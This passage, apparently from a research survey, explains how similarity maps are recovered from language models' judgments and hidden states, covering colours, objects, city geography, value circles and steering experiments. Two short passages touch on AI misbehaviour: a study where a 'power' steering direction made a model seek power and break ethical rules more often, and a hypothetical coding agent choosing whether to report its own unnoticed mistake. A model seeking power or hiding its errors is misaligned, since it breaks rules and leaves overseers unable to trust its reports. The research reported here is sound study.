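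The next table shows how much of the variance in people's choices the model explained with each eight-dimensional map. The simpler version of the model has only the three parameters above. The fuller version has 16 because it adds five more attributes that people had rated and gives each dimension its own weight.

| Source of the map | Simpler version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 92.7% |
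| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| People | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

In the simpler version, the maps from GPT-4o and Llama predicted people's choices better than the map made from people's own similarity ratings. The researchers think the human ratings were too noisy. Most pairs had only one or two ratings, so a single careless or unusual answer could move a pair far up or down the ranking. The classification data combine the answers of many learners, so their differences largely cancel out. A model that rates every pair by one consistent standard may come closer to what people see on average than one or two people do.

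That is plausible, but GPT-4o may instead recognise granite and obsidian in the photographs and rate two rocks as more alike because they are of the same type. Its map would then separate the categories that the learners were studying, and would predict their correct answers well even if it did not represent how rocks look any better than the human map. Collecting more human ratings per pair would help to distinguish these explanations, because if noise was the problem, the human map should then predict the answers about as well as GPT-4o's.

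GPT-4o's advantage also shrinks from 5.6 percentage points to 0.6 in the fuller version, where the human map has extra attributes and adjustable weights. A close match along the dimensions does not guarantee good predictions. Qwen's eight-dimensional map has the highest average correlation with the human one, but it predicts classification much worse than GPT-4o's or Llama's.

### Sixty-six dimensions of everyday objects

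Du and colleagues compared models and people on a much wider range of things. In an earlier experiment, 12,340 people had looked at photographs of three objects at a time and picked the odd one out, making 4.7 million usable choices about 1,854 objects. Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to two models from 2023. They gave Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs, and ChatGPT-3.5 only the name and a short description of each object.

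They turned the choices into coordinates with sparse positive similarity embedding, which uses the formula given in the previous section. Unlike MDS, this method bases similarity on products of coordinates instead of distances, requires coordinates to be non-negative, and penalises large ones. The penalty leaves most coordinates at or near zero, so only a few dimensions describe each object.

These restrictions give the axes a meaning that they lack in ordinary MDS. Suppose a lion has coordinates (1, 0) and a car (0, 1), where the axes stand for "animal" and "vehicle". Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would keep all the similarities the same but give one of the two objects a negative coordinate, which the method does not allow. A researcher can therefore try to name each axis directly. However, similarity no longer behaves like closeness on a map. If a lion scores 3 on "animal" and a sponge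 scores 1, the sponge's similarity to the lion is 3, but its similarity to itself is only 1.

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because the human choices had given 66. Most were easy to name, such as "food-related" or "animal-related". The dimensions predicted new choices by the same judge fairly well, considering how much each judge's answers varied when the researchers repeated a question:

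| Judge | Choices predicted | Highest possible | Dimensions that match a human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 31 of 66 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 42 of 66 |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | – |

Guessing would get 33.3%. Here a match means a correlation above 0.4, which is a fairly lenient standard.

People's choices produced separate dimensions for white, red and black, but neither model's choices did. The models instead divided some categories more finely, with dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock. ChatGPT-3.5 received definitions, which could explain its missing color dimensions, because a definition of a fire engine may not mention that it is red. But Gemini received the photographs, so the form of the input cannot be the whole explanation.

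Du and colleagues compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at thousands of natural scenes. They fitted programs to estimate each scene's score on each of the 66 dimensions, then compared the similarities between scenes with the similarities between patterns of brain activity. ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as those from human choices, and Gemini's did about 85% as well. When the researchers instead used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's did about 90% as well as the human dimensions, and Gemini's nearly matched them. The second test is easier because it can weight the dimensions differently at each point. The programs that scored the scenes may account for some of the success in both tests.

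### Newer models and the same kind of test

More capable models do not always produce maps closer to people's. Studdiford and colleagues compared the maps from their 77 open models with a human map of the same objects. Instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a close match. Larger models also tended to match better, but OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 matched less well than some of the open models. Models agreed with people more on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and agreed less on words with several meanings.

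Athreya and Malladi (2026, *More Accurate, Less Human*) tested 45 models that process images, including 23 commercial ones. In two of the four tasks, the models picked the odd one out, from photographs of objects in one and from coloured marks like those on a chart in the other. Ten of the commercial models agreed with people about the objects more often than the best of the 15 simpler image models did, but none of the seven small open vision-language models did better than guessing by position. Models that did well on one task often did not do well on another. The correlations between model rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

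In another task, the models had to identify objects from their silhouettes. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those 34 matched people as closely as people match each other in which silhouettes they got wrong. A model that recognises objects well therefore doesn't necessarily see them as people do.

### Senses and movement in word meanings

A model might agree with people about which tones are alike without knowing what role hearing plays in a concept such as "thunder". Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested that kind of knowledge by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. Most of the answers date from 2023. Seven dimensions were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word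 is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about actions with different parts of the body.

Xu and colleagues checked on which dimensions a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agree with each other. GPT-4 reached that level on all seven non-sensory dimensions, four of the six sensory ones and two of the five for movement. The other three models together reached it in 9 of 21 cases for the non-sensory dimensions, and in none for the senses or movement. They later found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, performed much like GPT-4.

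They also treated each word's ratings as coordinates, computed the distances between words, and correlated the models' distances with people's. This method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares two arrangements of the same items without drawing a map. For the GPT models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory dimensions, but 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was about 0.23 lower for the senses and 0.22 lower for movement. One likely reason both groups of models did worse on movement is that people seldom write down which muscles they use to do something.

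Training on images may help models match human judgments. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on dimensions related to vision. The strength of a dimension's relation to vision explained 70% of the variation in that improvement, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, and concluded that it came from better learning from text. Neither comparison isolates the effect of images, because the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways.

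A follow-up with more recent models suggests that the form of the question matters at least as much. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When models rated nouns on 14 dimensions such as emotion and touch, the best reached an average correlation with people's ratings of 0.76, against an estimated maximum of 0.89. But when models listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", the mix of properties they listed had a correlation with people's of no more than 0.37, against a maximum of about 0.97. Models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

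Larger models did better on the ratings but not reliably better on the lists. Similarity judgments are closer to the rating task, since the model gives a number for a relation the researcher has chosen. A human-like map may therefore overstate how much a model would use the same distinctions in open-ended writing.

### What agreement with people shows

A model can match human perception without perceiving anything. Similarly, Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind understood colour concepts much as sighted people do. Language models can learn from far more text than any person could read. In the colour experiments, GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.53 even with words that people merely associate with a colour.

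Hidden states also suggest that colour words matter. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the models' arrangement of colours was closer to a standard map of human colour perception when the descriptions contained a basic colour term. *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) likewise attributes models' success at sensory similarity to patterns in language. It found that models did not reproduce regularities in how human imagination is organised that recur across different groups of people.

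Agreement with people validates the method by showing that scaling can recover a known structure, such as the colour wheel or the octave, when a model's answers contain it. Researchers can then be more confident in maps of subjects that have no human map to check against. Agreement also partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of accuracy.

A result that nearly every model would give, such as a colour wheel, is little help in understanding how a particular model differs from others. To find those differences, researchers have to look at the pairs that the model rates differently from people and from other models, and check that the gaps are larger than the noise in either set of ratings. GPT-4's frequent use of "turquoise" and Gemini's missing colour dimensions are better clues to what is peculiar to those models than a colour wheel, provided that they persist when researchers reword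 the question or add more dimensions.

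## Do they recover what a model knows about places and how it orders values?

Judgments about places and values are closer to beliefs than judgments about colours and tones are. The distance from Albany to Dallas is a fact, so a model's answer is right or wrong regardless of what people think. Values can't be checked against facts in this way, but psychologists have found a regular pattern in how people's values relate to one another, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models.

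### City maps from newspapers

Researchers recovered rough maps from text well before modern language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied 50 large American cities using samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They applied latent semantic analysis, which gives words similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts. They then computed the cosine between the vectors for every pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling to place the cities in two dimensions. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet of paper.

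| Source of the map | Stress | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 32.1% | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 35.3% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 34.4% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Short word sequences from the web | 40.2% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Students' average placements | – | 0.81 | 0.83 |

News stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look alike in the newspaper data only because "Tennessee" follows both. To check for this, the researchers also counted how often city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text.

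All four text maps are crude. In Borg's simulations, random numbers for 50 items gave an average stress of 37%. The programs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the newspaper maps seem to fit only slightly better than chance and the web map no better. The maps' coordinates still correlate with the real ones, so text contains some geography. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that traditional text models depend on place names occurring together directly to recover geography.

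### City names inside early language models

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tested whether the internal representations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, contain geographic information. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from a model's representation of its name, using 80% of a list of 3,527 cities, and tested them on the rest. With linear probes, the average error ranged from 3,077 km for the larger BERT to 4,498 km for GPT-2. Probes trained on shuffled coordinates were off by about 7,000 km. The models' representations therefore roughly indicate a city's continent but not much more. Word2Vec, an older program that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did about as well as the language models.

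The researchers also compared cities without training a probe. In Word2Vec, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for two cities in the same country and 0.24 for two in different countries. In GPT-2, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. Mean-centring the hidden states might have widened the gap in GPT-2.

### A map from the distances a model states

Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, applied multidimensional scaling to distances given by a language model. They had Meta's LLaMA-13B complete sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is" for pairs drawn from 93 American cities, and used the answers to place the cities on a two-dimensional map. To predict each city's location, they used Procrustes alignment to fit the other 92 cities on the map to their real coordinates, then applied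 the same transformation to the remaining city.

The researchers repeated this with other measures of dissimilarity. For one, they had the model continue phrases such as "Albany, New York is near" and counted how often it named each city. For another, they counted how often two cities appeared in the same sentence of a large web corpus. The table gives the average error in kilometres, first using all 93 cities and then using only cities in the same census division (the US has nine).

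| Source of dissimilarities | Whole country | Within a division |
|---|---|---|
| Real distances | 190 | 57 |
| Distances stated by LLaMA | 347 | 177 |
| Cities LLaMA named after "near" | 751 | 329 |
| Names in the same sentence | 1,237 | 426 |
| Random baseline | 1,440 | 483 |

Even the real distances give an error of 190 km, so 347 km is a good result by comparison. The 190 km error probably arises because the alignment treated latitude and longitude as a flat grid. In the middle of the United States, a degree of longitude is only about four-fifths as long as a degree of latitude, and a single change of scale cannot fit both.

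The scaling program also started from the true coordinates of the 92 known cities, which gave it a considerable head start. This head start cannot explain the model's success, because scaling the sentence counts from the same coordinates did little better than chance.

Nonmetric scaling might have recovered more geography from the sentence counts. The researchers turned each count into a dissimilarity by taking its reciprocal, so a pair that occurs together once is treated as 1,000 times as far apart as a pair that occurs together 1,000 times. They then used metric scaling, which tries to preserve such ratios.

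### What a map adds to asking for coordinates

Bhandari and colleagues also tried the simpler method of asking the model to locate the 3,527 cities in the earlier study. Asking LLaMA-13B for "geo-coordinates" produced usable answers for 89% of cities, with an average error of 864 km. Asking for "latitude and longitude" reduced the average error to 386 km but produced usable answers for only 31%. These errors can't be compared with those of the American map because the cities are spread across the world.

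Distances between cities can show whether a model's answers fit together, whereas any list of coordinates forms a map, even if the model guessed every one. The 93 cities form 4,278 pairs, but a flat map of them has only 186 coordinates, so the distances may not fit any map. Suppose a model computes distances from a stored layout in which Denver is 200 km too far west. Many of its distances to Denver will be wrong, but all of them will fit a single map. If it has instead memorised each distance separately and gets some of them wrong, no map will fit them all. The errors could be equally large in both cases, but the stress would be zero only in the first, so researchers who report location errors should report stress as well.

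The difference matters because a model can give good answers without a consistent layout. Quality Digest reports on a study in which a model gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York City without forming an accurate map of it. When the researchers closed some streets and added detours, the model's performance fell sharply.

Distances alone don't determine which side of a map is east, as Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge about their own map. In the LLaMA experiment, the 92 known cities fixed the map's orientation. Without them, the researcher would need to ask something else, such as whether Denver is west of Chicago, to distinguish an accurate model from one that had the whole country reversed, with Boston on the Pacific.

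### Geography in newer models

LLaMA-13B is several generations old, and newer studies have mostly used other tests. The post *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth*, from August 2025, samples points evenly across the globe and asks a model whether each is land or water. In a note with the same title, Willison (2025) explains that the shading on the resulting maps shows the model's confidence, which is taken from its probabilities where available and otherwise from four repeated answers. Willison thought the map from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the better ones. A reader commented on the post that many models draw New Zealand clearly but have trouble separating Madagascar from Africa.

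The model answers about each point separately and is never shown the map, so recognisable continents are good evidence that its answers reflect a single layout. Models are also unlikely to have memorised these answers, whereas they could have memorised the distances between large cities, which are easy to find online. Each question contains coordinates, so the map has a definite east and west.

The form of the question still affects a model's answers. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) defined two places as close if they were nearer than the median pair. When models had to label pairs of British places close or far, most called many of the close pairs far. When they chose among three named places instead, their dividing line moved to between 92% and 94% of the median distance. Such a shift would change a map made from close-or-far answers, but not a nonmetric map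 made from ranked distances. Alibaba's smallest Qwen models did no better than guessing about distances across the United States.

A model with good knowledge of continents may still lack a coherent picture of a city. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped hidden states for a grid of locations within a city and checked whether neighbouring locations fell into the same group. When the prompts identified locations by grid labels, the groups were largely fragmented.

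A map can also give credit for near misses. One task in *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand coordinates, gives no credit for naming a city next to the right one. On a map, the same mistake would be a small displacement.

### How correlations produce a circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people's values form a circle. Compatible values, such as independence and novelty, lie next to each other, and conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, lie on opposite sides. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement (such as power) with self-transcendence (such as care for others). The original theory has 10 values, and a later version has 19.

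The usual questionnaire for the 19 values describes 57 imaginary people, with statements such as "It is important to him to take care of people he is close to". Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. Researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their answers, compute the correlation between each pair of values across respondents, and apply multidimensional scaling to the correlations. In data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, the values form a rough circle in the expected order.

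A simplified case shows why. Suppose each person favours one direction on the circle, at angle θ, and rates a value at angle φ above or below their own average in proportion to cos(φ − θ). If people's favoured directions are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values is

r = cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

Values 30° apart on a circle correlate at 0.87, values 90° apart at 0, and opposite values at −1. Converting each correlation r into a dissimilarity with √(2 − 2r) gives 0.52, 1.41 and 2. These equal the straight-line distances between the points when the circle has radius 1, so multidimensional scaling recovers the circle.

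The circle depends on differences between people. If everyone favoured the same direction, their ratings would not differ and there would be no correlations to scale. This makes it hard to find the circle in a single language model.

### How far the circle depends on the prompt

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, 300 times with each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The others also had the model answer as a person with a particular name, as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as someone who held a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The researchers call this last prompt a value anchor. They scaled the correlations across runs, aligned each map with the human one, and added up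 the squared differences:

| Prompt | Lowest misfit | Highest misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Name | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Invented character | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 | 0.23 |

If the researchers first scaled both maps to the same standard size, as common software does, each misfit equals 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the aligned maps. Borg's random maps of 20 points had an average correlation of 0.31, which gives a misfit of about 0.90. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.92 and 0.88 at the two temperatures, so its map was about as far from the human map as a random map would be. The best value-anchor score, 0.10, corresponds to a correlation of 0.95.

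With the basic prompt, models either gave nearly the same answers every time or answered inconsistently about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that we cannot treat a language model as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. With the value anchor, models rated the named value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the values opposite it lowest. For every model except the smaller Gemma 2, the ratings followed a sine curve, much like the cosine in the simplified case. By using these anchors, the researchers in effect supplied a population spread evenly around the circle.

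However, the prompt mentioned only one value, and the models had to infer the other 18. Their answers evidently reflect real knowledge about people, such as that someone devoted to rules is unlikely to care much for novelty, but they do not show which of these values, if any, the models hold.

### The circle in the questionnaire's wording

A researcher can recover much of the circle without any answers. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) ran the 57 statements through models that turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They mean-centred the embeddings because the shared wording otherwise hid the opposition between conflicting values. Then they combined the statements for each value and correlated the 19 values with one another.

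For the best model, these correlations had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ones across the 171 pairs of values, which accounts for 55% of the variance. Ordinal scaling arranged the values in a recognisable circle. After alignment with the human map, its two coordinates had congruence coefficients of 0.88 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

The embedding model does not rate whether a statement describes it, so the circle must come from the meaning of the statements or from training text about Schwartz's theory, which is possible because the questionnaire is available online. A chat model that arranges the names of values in a circle could be using the same knowledge of language. The result is still useful for designing questionnaires, but it means that such a circle is very weak evidence of a model's own values.

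### Forcing models to set priorities

A model answering a questionnaire can rate everything as important. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, which makes respondents rank statements against each other. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, with room for only eight in the top column and eight in the bottom. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and the researchers used the rankings to place the statements in the same nine columns.

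The human sorts revealed three common viewpoints, which the researchers labelled Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Each statement's positions in these viewpoints served as its three coordinates. For each model, the researchers computed three coordinates per statement from the variation between its ten sorts, then aligned the human and model coordinates. The correlations after alignment ranged from 0.04 to 0.37. Borg's random flat maps of 100 points averaged 0.14 after alignment, so the lower scores probably show no resemblance.

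But these scores compare two different kinds of variation, so a low score may mean only that a model is consistent. The human coordinates come from disagreements between people, while the model's come from differences between its repeated sorts, which may be mostly noise. A model with completely firm priorities would produce ten identical sorts and have no coordinates. This happened with two Qwen3 models, whose scores are undefined. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sorts were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.997 at temperature 0, and its alignment score was 0.07. GPT-5.1's sorts had an average correlation of only 0.47, and its score was 0.37, the highest of any model.

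Comparing average rankings avoids this problem. Each model's average ranking correlated only weakly with the human viewpoint it most resembled, with a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. Yet Rozen and colleagues found that many models ranked the 19 broad values much as people do, with correlations above 0.8. Ranking 140 statements at once may be too hard for models to do reliably. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its old and new average rankings was only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

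### Knowing how things relate without believing them

A language model can explain which values belong together and which conflict without accepting any of them, just as a scholar of religion can with doctrines. The same is true of places. Researchers have used the method behind the newspaper maps to recover a map of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*, and a model may know that Mordor is far from the Shire without representing either as a real place.

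If a model rates claims by how similar their meanings are, its opinion of them need not affect the ratings at all. But suppose a researcher asks how alike two claims are in how likely they are to be true, so that the ratings depend on nothing but belief. Take three claims about a new drug:

- A: It lowers blood pressure.
- B: It prevents strokes.
- C: It damages the liver.

One model gives these claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The first thinks the drug is effective and probably safe, and the second thinks it is useless and probably harmful. If each model reports the difference between the probabilities as its dissimilarity, both produce this matrix:

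| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

Scaling puts the claims on a line, with A and B close together and C far away. The two models disagree about all three claims, but their maps are identical. As with the reversed map of the United States, the distances do not show which end of the line is "true" and which is "false".

In this example, one direct question is enough to determine the probabilities. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, then C must be 0.2, because the only other number 0.7 away is 1.6, which is not a probability. B must then be 0.8. The map shows how the claims relate to each other, but a direct answer is needed to find out what the model believes. For values, evidence of what the model prefers serves the same purpose.

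### Checking a map against what a model does

The simplest way to check a geographical map is to see whether the model makes the same mistakes when it answers other questions. In the LLaMA experiment, the map made from the model's stated distances put Dallas some way from its true position. A researcher could ask the model which cities are near Dallas, or which ones a flight from Dallas to Chicago would pass over. If its wrong answers match the map's errors, the answers and the map probably come from the same layout. Correct answers are less informative, because the model could have learned each one separately.

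To study a model's values, researchers can intervene on its hidden states. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied Schwartz's ten original values in several open models. For each value, they averaged the hidden states over responses that expressed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not. They did this once for responses the model gave with no special instructions, which they call intrinsic, and once for responses it gave when prompted to prioritise the value. The two directions overlapped, and the researchers extracted their shared component.

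In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a two-dimensional projection of the ten shared directions grouped the values broadly as Schwartz's circle predicts. The differences between the intrinsic and prompted directions did not form a circle. The researchers also added the original directions to the hidden states as the model answered. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, this raised the chosen value's score by an average of 1.86 points with the intrinsic directions and 2.44 with the prompted ones. The additions also made the model favour that value more often in written dilemmas. In a separate benchmark, adding the power direction made the model seek power and break ethical rules more often, and adding the benevolence direction had the opposite effect.

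This is much better evidence than a map alone, because the directions change what the model does. But adding a large multiple of a direction only shows what the direction can cause. Removing the direction and checking whether the model's ordinary choices change would test more directly how much the model normally relies on it. The experiment also does not show that the circular arrangement matters. If the arrangement does matter, pushing the model towards benevolence should also strengthen neighbouring values and weaken opposite ones, by amounts the map predicts.

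Another approach is to derive the structure of models' values from what they write, without assuming one in advance. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, measured the values expressed in free text by 33 models, each with 21 prompts. Instead of Schwartz's circle, they found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Scores on these factors were better than scores on Schwartz's values at predicting which of two models was safer. However, the researchers measured the values from the models' responses to the safety benchmark's own prompts, so the test does not show how well the factors predict behaviour in other situations.

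A researcher could combine these ideas without access to hidden states. They would first map ten values from a model's similarity judgments. Next, they would give the model tasks in which it must sacrifice one value for another, and find what psychologists call its ideal point, the point on the map whose distances to the values best predict its choices. They would then use that point to predict choices in new tasks. A ranking of the ten values would be a good baseline, because it can also predict choices but ignores how the values relate. If the ideal point, which takes only two numbers on a flat map, predicts new choices as well as the full ranking, the arrangement on the map reflects something about the model's priorities. If it predicts them badly, the model may have learned how people's values fit together but not use that arrangement in its own choices.

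The tasks should involve actions as well as opinions, because models do not always act on the values they state. For example, a model working as a coding agent might have to choose between finishing on time and reporting a mistake that nobody else has noticed. The researcher should also vary the instructions, since a preference that disappears when the prompt changes may belong to the role the original prompt described.

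## Does a map drawn from a model's answers match its internal representations?

Psychologists can check a map of people's similarity judgments against their mental representations only indirectly, for example with brain recordings. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment in which researchers recorded the brain waves of people listening to stories. The similarities between words in the recordings correlated at only about 0.09 with those in ELMo, an early language model. A correlation that low could mean that brains and language models arrange words differently, or that the recordings are too coarse to tell.

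Open-weight language models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model, are easier to check. A researcher can ask such a model about a set of words, record its hidden states for the same words, and compare the similarities from its answers with those from its hidden states.

### Comparing two sets of similarities

The standard way to make this comparison is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Xu and colleagues used to compare models with people. The researcher correlates the similarities of the same pairs of items in both systems. Suppose a model rates the similarity of four words from 1 to 9, and the researcher also computes the cosines between their hidden states:

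| Pair | Model's rating | Cosine between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, tiger | 8 | 0.6 |
| Cat, spoon | 2 | 0.3 |
| Cat, hammer | 1 | 0.0 |
| Tiger, spoon | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tiger, hammer | 2 | 0.1 |
| Spoon, hammer | 4 | 0.7 |

The correlation between the two columns is high (0.80), mainly because both separate animals from tools. The columns differ on which pair is most alike, so a high RSA correlation does not guarantee that the details match. Correlating the ranks instead of the numbers gives 0.87. Ranks are the fairer comparison for nonmetric scaling, but many studies correlate the numbers themselves.

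RSA compares the relations between words within each system, rather than comparing the two systems' hidden states directly, so it does not require Procrustes alignment. Ramidi and Scharp point out that if we trained the same program twice from different random starting numbers, its list of numbers for "cat" would be different each time, but the relations between "cat" and the other words would stay the same.

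### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

Schiekiera and colleagues used RSA to compare the answers of eight open-weight models (7 to 14 billion parameters) with the same models' hidden states. They collected more than 17.5 million responses about 5,000 common nouns (12.5 million forced choices and 5.0 million free associations). They compared the similarities between nouns in these responses with the similarities between the nouns' mean-centred hidden states at every layer, placing each noun in four kinds of text. Each comparison used a sample of 500,000 noun pairs.

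For comparison, they also tested two older programs, FastText and BERT, and the average similarities between hidden states in the other seven models. The table gives the average correlation with a model's own hidden states.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
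| BERT | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 means the forced choices account for about 18% of the variation in hidden-state similarity. The correlation depended heavily on the model and the text around the noun. It was 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B when the text was the instructions for the forced-choice task, but only 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B when the researchers averaged hidden states over ordinary sentences. It was also higher for the most common third of nouns (0.47) than for the least common third (0.37).

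People often read a map by looking at which items are next to each other, so Schiekiera and colleagues also compared each noun's nearest neighbours. On average, only one of a noun's five nearest neighbours by forced choice was also among its five nearest by hidden states. For the 200 nearest neighbours, the overlap was 29%. Both overlaps are far above the 0.1% and 4% expected by chance, but someone reading a map of the forced choices would often be wrong about which words are closest together inside the model.

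RSA compares the full matrices, so it leaves open whether a map with only a few dimensions would match equally well. In an appendix, the researchers used singular value decomposition, a relative of metric scaling, to compress each noun's responses to 600, 300 or 100 numbers. The correlation with hidden states was stable for forced choices, but for free associations it improved with stronger compression, which suggests that rare and idiosyncratic responses had obscured some of the agreement. The stable forced-choice result is encouraging for maps, but 100 dimensions are far more than the two or three of a typical map.

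### What the model's own answers add

The other models' hidden states predicted a model's hidden states much better than that model's own answers did. This comparison somewhat favours the other models. The researchers measured all the hidden states in the same way and averaged them over many layers, which reduces noise, while answers are a different kind of data with their own noise.

Schiekiera and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers add information about its hidden states beyond what the other sources provide. They first predicted hidden-state similarity from FastText, BERT and the other models, then added the model's own answers as a predictor. They fitted these predictions on pairs from 4,000 nouns and tested them on pairs from the remaining 1,000, so every test word was new.

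Adding the answers raised the share of variance explained among the test pairs from 56.9% to 58.7% (the 59% mentioned earlier). This rise of 1.8 percentage points doesn't quite match the 2.2 points that the paper reports for forced choices alone, but either way the average gain was only about two points. The gain was sometimes much larger, such as 15.9 points for Gemma 2 9B with averaged sentences.

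A small gain means that most of what the answers reveal about a model's hidden states is common to all eight models, not that the answers are uninformative. A map of everyday nouns therefore mainly shows how language models in general arrange them. If a commercial model with secret internals resembles open-weight models, a researcher might even learn more about its arrangement by examining several of those than by asking the commercial model.

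The answers still differ from model to model. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns. It was right 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Small but consistent differences are enough for a classifier to tell the models apart, and some of them may come from how a model tends to answer. A researcher could test whether a peculiarity in one model's map also appears in its internal representations by checking whether its hidden states differ from those of other models for the same pairs.

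### Shared structure and reality

Ramidi and Scharp review evidence that even systems trained on different kinds of data arrange things similarly. In one experiment, researchers matched ten categories of images with their names without giving the program any correct pairs. They tried every possible matching and kept the one that best aligned the similarities between images with the similarities between words. At best, this method matched all ten categories correctly.

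Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola explain such agreement by arguing that models are converging on an accurate picture of the world, a view they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the structure is shared but deny that it represents reality at its most fundamental. For example, the word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, although dragons don't exist.

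Despite this objection, the shared structure may still be accurate where it concerns real things, such as cities. But agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy by itself, because models trained on much the same text tend to share its fictions and mistakes as well as its facts.

### Testing a shape with supervised scaling

RSA gives a single number for the whole arrangement, but a model may use only a small part of its hidden states to represent a particular quantity, such as a date. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a way to look for such a part. They gave models prompts about three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by "The first person that took a bus was". Their method then has five steps:

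1. Label each prompt with the quantity of interest. Here this is the date that answers the question, as a fraction of the year from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a shape, such as a line or a circle, and compute how far apart the labels should be on it.
3. Apply classical metric scaling to these ideal distances to get a target position for each prompt.
4. Fit a linear projection that brings the hidden states as close as possible to the target positions.
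5. Apply the projection to hidden states from other prompts and measure how well the distances between them match the ideal ones.

For a circle, the ideal distance is

d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the difference between two dates. Mid-January is at about 0.04 and mid-December at about 0.96, so δ is 0.92. On a line that is nearly the greatest possible distance. On the circle the distance is only 0.50, out of a maximum of 2, because December is next to January.

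The measure of misfit is

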